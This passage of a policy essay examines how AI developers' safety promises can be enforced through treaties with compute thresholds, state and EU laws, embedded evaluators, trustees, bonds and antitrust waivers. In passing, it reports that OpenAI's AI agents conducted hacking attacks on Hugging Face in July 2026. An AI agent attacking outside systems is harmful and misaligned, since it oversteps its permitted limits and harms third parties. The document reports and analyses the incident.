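| Active shields | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. | Either side may deceive the sensors, and the United States could keep ordinary weapons as well. |
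| Automatic degradation | A first strike by the United States shuts down some of its own key assets, such as military data centres. | A false alarm could disable its defences, and it could build new systems without the trigger. |

The last of these has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This removed the protection that inaction usually gives whoever breaks a promise.

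Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of the three today. All three also depend on verification, and the hardest thing to verify is that something doesn't exist. China might inspect every American AI system it knew about and still fear that there was another in a secret data centre.

Their case for trying rests on uncertainty, which might make modest measures enough. In an invented example, a rival would lose 20 by starting a war now and 100 by being dominated later. It sees a 50 percent chance that dominance is technically possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would achieve it first, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 24, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the 80 percent to 60 percent, the expected loss falls to 18, and the rival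 waits. But if the rival were certain that dominance was possible and that the United States would get there first, restraint would have to lower the 80 percent to below 20 percent.

A promise to stop at a safety threshold is somewhat easier to enforce than a promise not to dominate. A state that trains a forbidden model breaks its promise before it has the model's power, so other countries can still cut off its chip supply or seize what it has placed in escrow if they discover the training run in time.

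### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty to address that problem. Developers could train smaller models freely, but above a certain amount of computing they would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. Government bodies known as AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. As in a company's if-then commitment, the pause would depend on a test result, but the developer would not decide whether the model had passed.

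Computing power is a practical trigger because training a large model takes many specialised chips, which come from few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Governments would track chip shipments, look for data centres by satellite and carry out inspections, some at short notice, as the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban can.

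The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better methods also let developers achieve the same results with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that first took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later and fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. The treaty would let the institutes revise the threshold, which would solve this problem but also give governments a chance to loosen it.

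The tests are a weaker step. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so an institute would often have to order a costly pause based on ambiguous evidence. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institute could instead require the developer to make a case that the risk is below a stated level. Unclear evidence would then count against the developer, though the institute would still have to judge the developer's case.

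The institutes also belong to the governments they are supposed to restrain. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, as Kraus reports, told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A new name may not mean worse testing, and Britain's institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings about new models. But a government that can redirect its institute so easily could also discourage it from finding a national champion's model too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. That body would need to be able to challenge an institute's verdict on a model as well as count the chips in a data centre.

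They also say that the treaty can't be effective without both the United States and China, and accept that the public and policymakers may have to see concrete harm before they support it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tested that idea. It led the White House to respond within three months, but with an accord that contained no threshold or pause.

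## Law and outside inspection: what can hold a promise when audiences do not

A company that signed the White House Accord can ignore it without breaking any law. But most of the signatories are also subject to statutes that carry penalties, and some have let outside inspectors in. These arrangements depend on the attention of fewer people than audience costs do. One official can be enough, if they learn of a breach and have the power and the will to act.

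### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and report on their new models. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), reproduced by Counsel Stack.

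SB 53 sets no safety threshold of its own, so a developer whose framework says only that it "may" halt cannot break the law by continuing.

The state depends heavily on developers to report themselves. Employees are the main check on this, since they can sue an employer that retaliates against them for raising a danger. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators weakened the bill before passing it by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and letting developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Officials may therefore know about a breach that customers and voters never hear of.

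The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a six-week delay reduced revenue during those weeks by just 1 percent, it would cost about $77 million, or 77 times the maximum fine. A lawsuit could still hurt more than the fine, because the attorney general could demand internal documents and make the breach public.

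New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028, so the state should depend less on what companies choose to report.

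The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce any serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. If a company matched Anthropic's third-quarter turnover for four quarters, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, two thousand times California's limit for one violation. The Commission has issued no known fines under these powers, which are four months old.

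The most prominent American case so far relies on older laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Under that law, a court can order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. OpenAI had earlier told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

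No company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, although outsiders have alleged breaches. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. SB 53 handles this kind of breach best, because anyone can check whether a document has been published. It is much harder to prove whether a safeguard was "sufficient".

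Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversaw it. A company can budget for a fine, but executives who defy an injunction risk contempt of court.

### A weaker document for the law

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses its legal duties partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker document of this kind. He said it contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company, according to Mowshowitz's post on their exchange.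 SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal use, but lets developers decide what to promise.

Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, because a company that could be fined for missing any published goal would publish only goals it was sure to meet. The same thing happened with Anthropic's voluntary policy when one of its thresholds became too demanding. With two documents, the company can announce ambitious aims and be legally bound only by modest ones.

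But the arrangement also means that the penalties don't apply to the promises people hear about. A customer who reads the voluntary policy may wrongly assume that California enforces it. Mowshowitz concludes that a law requiring risk reports will work only to the extent that companies accept its spirit, and he doubts that legislators could specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

A developer can also amend the document that SB 53 enforces. If the change is significant, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to delete a commitment quietly, but a company approaching a threshold could still weaken the document first and then comply with the weaker version. To prevent that, a law would have to set minimum content, as the EU partly does, or delay any weakening for several months.

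### False statements

Laws against deception also apply to voluntary documents. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claims to have run a test it never ran is clearly at legal risk, while one that promises to pause and later changes its mind faces much less risk unless someone can show that it never meant to pause. A prosecutor would have difficulty building a case on Anthropic's old promise, because the company withdrew it openly before it came due.

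When Anthropic listed in November, its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), exposed it to investor lawsuits if it misstated or left out an important fact. That risk makes the prospectus more believable about what Anthropic had already done. In a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights. Even Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, accepts that there was probably some delay, because lying in a prospectus is legally risky. The filing is therefore better evidence of the delay than Amodei's essay a month later.

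Anthropic's prospectus offers little assurance about future pauses. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also says that Anthropic describes automating AI research as central to its business and warns that it would lose to rivals without it. A shareholder who expected Anthropic to pause alone would struggle to claim that the prospectus was misleading.

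The filing also warns that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Since it also warns that safety could slow the company down, either outcome could happen without making the prospectus false. Securities lawyers encourage this breadth, which makes such filings a poor source of firm promises.

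Investors who sue must also have lost money. If a developer secretly abandons a pause and its shares rise 10 percent because the new model sells well, its shareholders have nothing to recover until the truth comes out and the price falls. By then the model may have been on the market for a year. The people a dangerous model might hurt may also own no shares.

### Evaluators inside the company

Legal enforcement needs evidence, and the companies hold most of it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

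Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI then promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

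METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what they covered, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress an unwelcome finding by declaring it confidential.

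UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A company can truthfully say it works with many independent evaluators even if only one has both top-tier access and the freedom to publish.

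METR's first long review shows how much evidence a company can redact. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In November they reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The review began two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, so it doesn't show that those terms have failed. Mowshowitz concludes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of employee-like access, because full access would expose trade secrets and be expensive to manage.

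Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant, Jacob Krell, who compares them unfavourably with the teams of examiners that regulators place inside large banks. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He would judge the scheme by whether the team grows as the models improve.

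Evaluators' financial ties raise further doubts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The same article says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That would be $200 million a year, a small share of Accenture's revenue but a large sum for the people running the project. These ties give people who already distrust Anthropic a reason to discount a favourable finding, though they do not show that anyone has softened their findings.

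The June version of Anthropic's proposals had a partial remedy. It would have had evaluators rated and assigned to companies so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Even a perfect evaluator could not impose penalties. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners are effective only because the government can seriously penalize a bank. Embedded evaluation would be much stronger if combined with a statute. If METR reported that Anthropic had departed from its legal framework, California's attorney general would have the evidence that SB 53 otherwise makes hard to get.

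### Trustees, contracts and bonds

Companies can also give outsiders power over the people who make the decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board and can remove those directors, so the trustees could replace them if they abandoned a safety threshold. But the trustees' general duty is to see that the company balances profit against its public mission, and no rule requires them to act at a particular level of danger.

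The trust's independence also has limits. A special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, except the election of the trust's directors. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which he describes as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. The trust is therefore a stronger check on outside shareholders who want faster growth than on the founders if they change their minds.

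OpenAI's closest equivalent came from a negotiation with officials. When the company restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general said he had secured concessions that would ensure safety was a priority (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Under terms OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Officials could demand terms that OpenAI might never have offered voluntarily because it needed the states' approval to restructure, an opportunity they will not often have.

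Customers could write thresholds into contracts. A hospital group might insist on a refund if its supplier released a model before completing certain tests. The group would then have a clear right to sue, and a court could enforce the clause even if nobody else cared. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the customer's likely loss, so the refund could not be large enough to reflect the danger to the public. The customer could also waive the clause in return for a discount.

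A financial bond avoids some of these problems. The developer would deposit money with an independent holder and forfeit it if an agreed evaluator found a breach. Suppose breaking a pause would gain a developer $2 billion, and the evaluator has a 60 percent chance of detecting it. The bond would deter the breach only if 60 percent of its value were more than $2 billion, so it would have to exceed about $3.3 billion. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion available when it filed its prospectus, so it could afford that. If the deposit earned interest, a developer that kept its promise would lose very little. The bond is an almost pure case of tying hands, and it resembles the fixed outside penalty in the earlier formal example.

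American coal companies have posted similar bonds for decades to guarantee that they will restore land after mining. Some states let large companies guarantee the work with their own finances instead of a deposit, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI bond would have to be money held by a third party, and the amount would have to increase as the company grew. No AI developer is known to have posted one.

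### Pausing together without becoming a cartel

The evolutionary model of two racing teams favoured promises that each side makes only if the other does too. American competition law makes such a bargain risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to hold back new products are plainly reducing competition. A company can be fined up to $100 million, its executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

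Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978, a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that its rule against engineers competing on price was needed because cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because competition law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and exceptions are left to Congress. AI developers could probably still share information about dangerous flaws, but an agreed six-month halt looks much more like the engineers' rule.

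Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety discussions between companies. The American Conservative sees this as permission to form a cartel. It argues that established developers would save money on training and no longer have to fear more ambitious competitors, and compares the idea to the industry associations that General Electric's president proposed during the Great Depression.

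It is reasonable to suspect that a joint pause is really a cartel, since in both cases the companies would at first release fewer models and spend less. An outside evaluator could help tell them apart by checking whether developers used the time to improve their safeguards. An antitrust waiver would also be harder to abuse if it covered only fixed periods and required the companies to publish what they had agreed.

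Companies can lawfully copy each other's restraint if each decides on its own, but a rival can then resume development at any time. A statute would solve the legal problem more cleanly, because developers would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with their competitors.

### The fight over Amodei's November proposals

Amodei proposed such a statute on 30 November. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mostly required disclosure, an approach Amodei had called insufficient in June. Under his plan, companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would have to accept government-approved testing and embedded evaluators. A federal agency would set capability limits and could block a model that exceeded them without matching safeguards. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly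 more capable model to help build its successors.

Besides being fairly easy to check, the waiting period would limit how often AI could improve itself. If each generation had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day rule that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26. None of these rules would limit how much more capable each generation was than the last.

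Some people who doubt Anthropic's motives support much of the plan. Mowshowitz strongly agrees that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had separately suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic regulation might be a good place to start, although their main proposal relied on international coordination.

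Opponents on the right expect the rules to protect the companies that can afford to comply. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, complains that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained on 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. That definition could in theory cover small developers. But Anthropic's June framework applied the same figure only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, which would exempt nearly all start-ups. The complaint is serious only if the sample legislation left out that condition.

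HotAir also argues that American rules would not bind Chinese developers, and that the supposedly independent auditors belong to Anthropic's social and financial circle. Its evidence supports the existence of these ties better than it supports the claim that Anthropic controls the auditors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, is quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) as saying that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but ignores whether the officials with the power to stop it would be trustworthy. A president who wanted to punish a company would be tempted to take control of a single agency that could block any model, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a practical concern.

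Others find the plan far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to AI that improves itself without human help. Two AI Futures Project researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued that case-by-case approval cannot work while nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. They fear that dangerous work would continue with official approval.

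That last objection applies to nearly every threshold based on tests. It is a reason to prefer simpler limits, such as a cap on computing power or a fixed wait, which depend less on measuring danger correctly. But these limits also restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained with little computing power.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He pointed to a 37-page draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress and that leaked in October.

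| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | A government agency, if the risk was unacceptable | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked and showed an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A government agency, before training, internal use or release |
| What would happen to state laws | Congress could override them only with rules at least as strict | It would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States could go further in most areas |

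Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and one of the company's policy leads said it would change the language on state laws. The draft and the essay took the company little effort to write, so neither is strong evidence of what it will do. Bullock suggested a better test, in which someone writes the bill that the essay describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports the bill. A promise to support specific text would be fairly easy to check, and lobbying records would help show whether the company spent money on it.

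### How legal promises come undone

A law can outlast the government that passed it, but some laws change before they apply. The table compares how each mechanism works and what it would take to remove it.

| Mechanism | Who detects a breach | Who acts | Penalty | Who can undo it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | The company itself, employees and, in Illinois from 2028, outside auditors | The attorney general, in California and New York | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | The company can rewrite its framework within days. A legislature or Congress would need months. |
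| EU AI Act | The Commission, through document requests and its own tests | The Commission | Up to 3 percent of turnover, or removal from the market | The EU's member states and parliament, in about eight months on recent evidence |
| Laws on false statements | Investors, regulators and former staff | Shareholders and public prosecutors | Damages, fines or court orders | Congress, states or courts, usually slowly. A company can use vaguer wording next time. |
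| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Nobody directly | Bad publicity | The company, when the agreement allows |
| Independent trustees | The trustees, if the company keeps them informed | The trustees | Removal of directors | At Anthropic, founders and employees voting together |
| Financial bond | An agreed evaluator | Whoever holds the money | Loss of the deposit | Nobody before it expires, if the terms are fixed |

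The EU's AI Act shows that a fixed date can be a weak commitment. From 2 August 2026, the Act was due to impose duties on most high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Companies that had prepared early gained nothing over those that had waited, and the next deadline will be harder to take seriously. Postponing a duty that nobody yet performs is easier than removing one that companies have paid to meet. The rules for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to safety thresholds, had already begun to apply and stayed in force.

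American state laws face a different threat: Congress can override them, and some Republicans have tried to get it to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump later signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, but an order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the administration needs help from Congress or the courts. By October 2026, California had opposed three such federal attempts, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

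CBS News reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards in 2026 and ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents. New laws on children's companion chatbots and chatbot-enabled toys will follow. These measures deal mostly with other harms, but they give more officials and companies a stake in state regulation.

Even a federal law with real limits could weaken the states' position if legislators traded away state powers to pass it. A later Congress or president might then loosen the federal rules, leaving no state rules to fall back on. Amodei's November position, a federal minimum with stronger state laws allowed, is more durable for this reason, although companies would have to comply with several sets of rules.

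### Whether a promise should outlast consent

Many of these mechanisms are meant to keep a limit in place after support for it has faded. The democratic objection is that voters who never agreed to a limit, or who have changed their minds, should be able to remove it. Those who want to bind them are also acting on uncertain forecasts, and some will profit from the rules.

Thomas Jefferson made a general version of this argument to James Madison in 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years, when most of the adults who had consented to it would be dead. Madison replied that some measures mainly benefit later generations, who can fairly share the burden. He added that people would stop making long-term investments if all laws kept expiring. Australia's power companies reacted similarly when they expected the carbon price to disappear.

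In AI, the strongest reply is that a rule delaying a release leaves future voters with more options than the release would. A later majority can quickly end a pause, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread across the internet. This argument is limited because some delays also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies waiting for an AI-designed treatment.

The objection is a good reason to make the strongest commitments difficult to enter. Sweden's constitution is one model, since parliament must approve most amendments twice, with an election in between. Under a similar rule, supporters of an AI limit would have to keep their majority through a campaign in which opponents could attack the limit before they could make it hard to repeal. This procedure is slow, and frontier models can change completely between two elections, so a country that used it for every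 threshold would mostly be entrenching old ones. It suits a general duty, such as keeping an independent inspector, better than the details of a test.

Ordinary legislation is much less of a problem. One American Congress cannot stop the next from repealing its statutes, so opponents of even the toughest AI law would only have to assemble a majority and win the president's signature or override a veto, all in public. Those steps make it harder for people in power to remove a limit that most voters support. If most voters oppose the limit, the steps give its supporters some months to persuade them, and a government that has not done so by then has little claim to more time.
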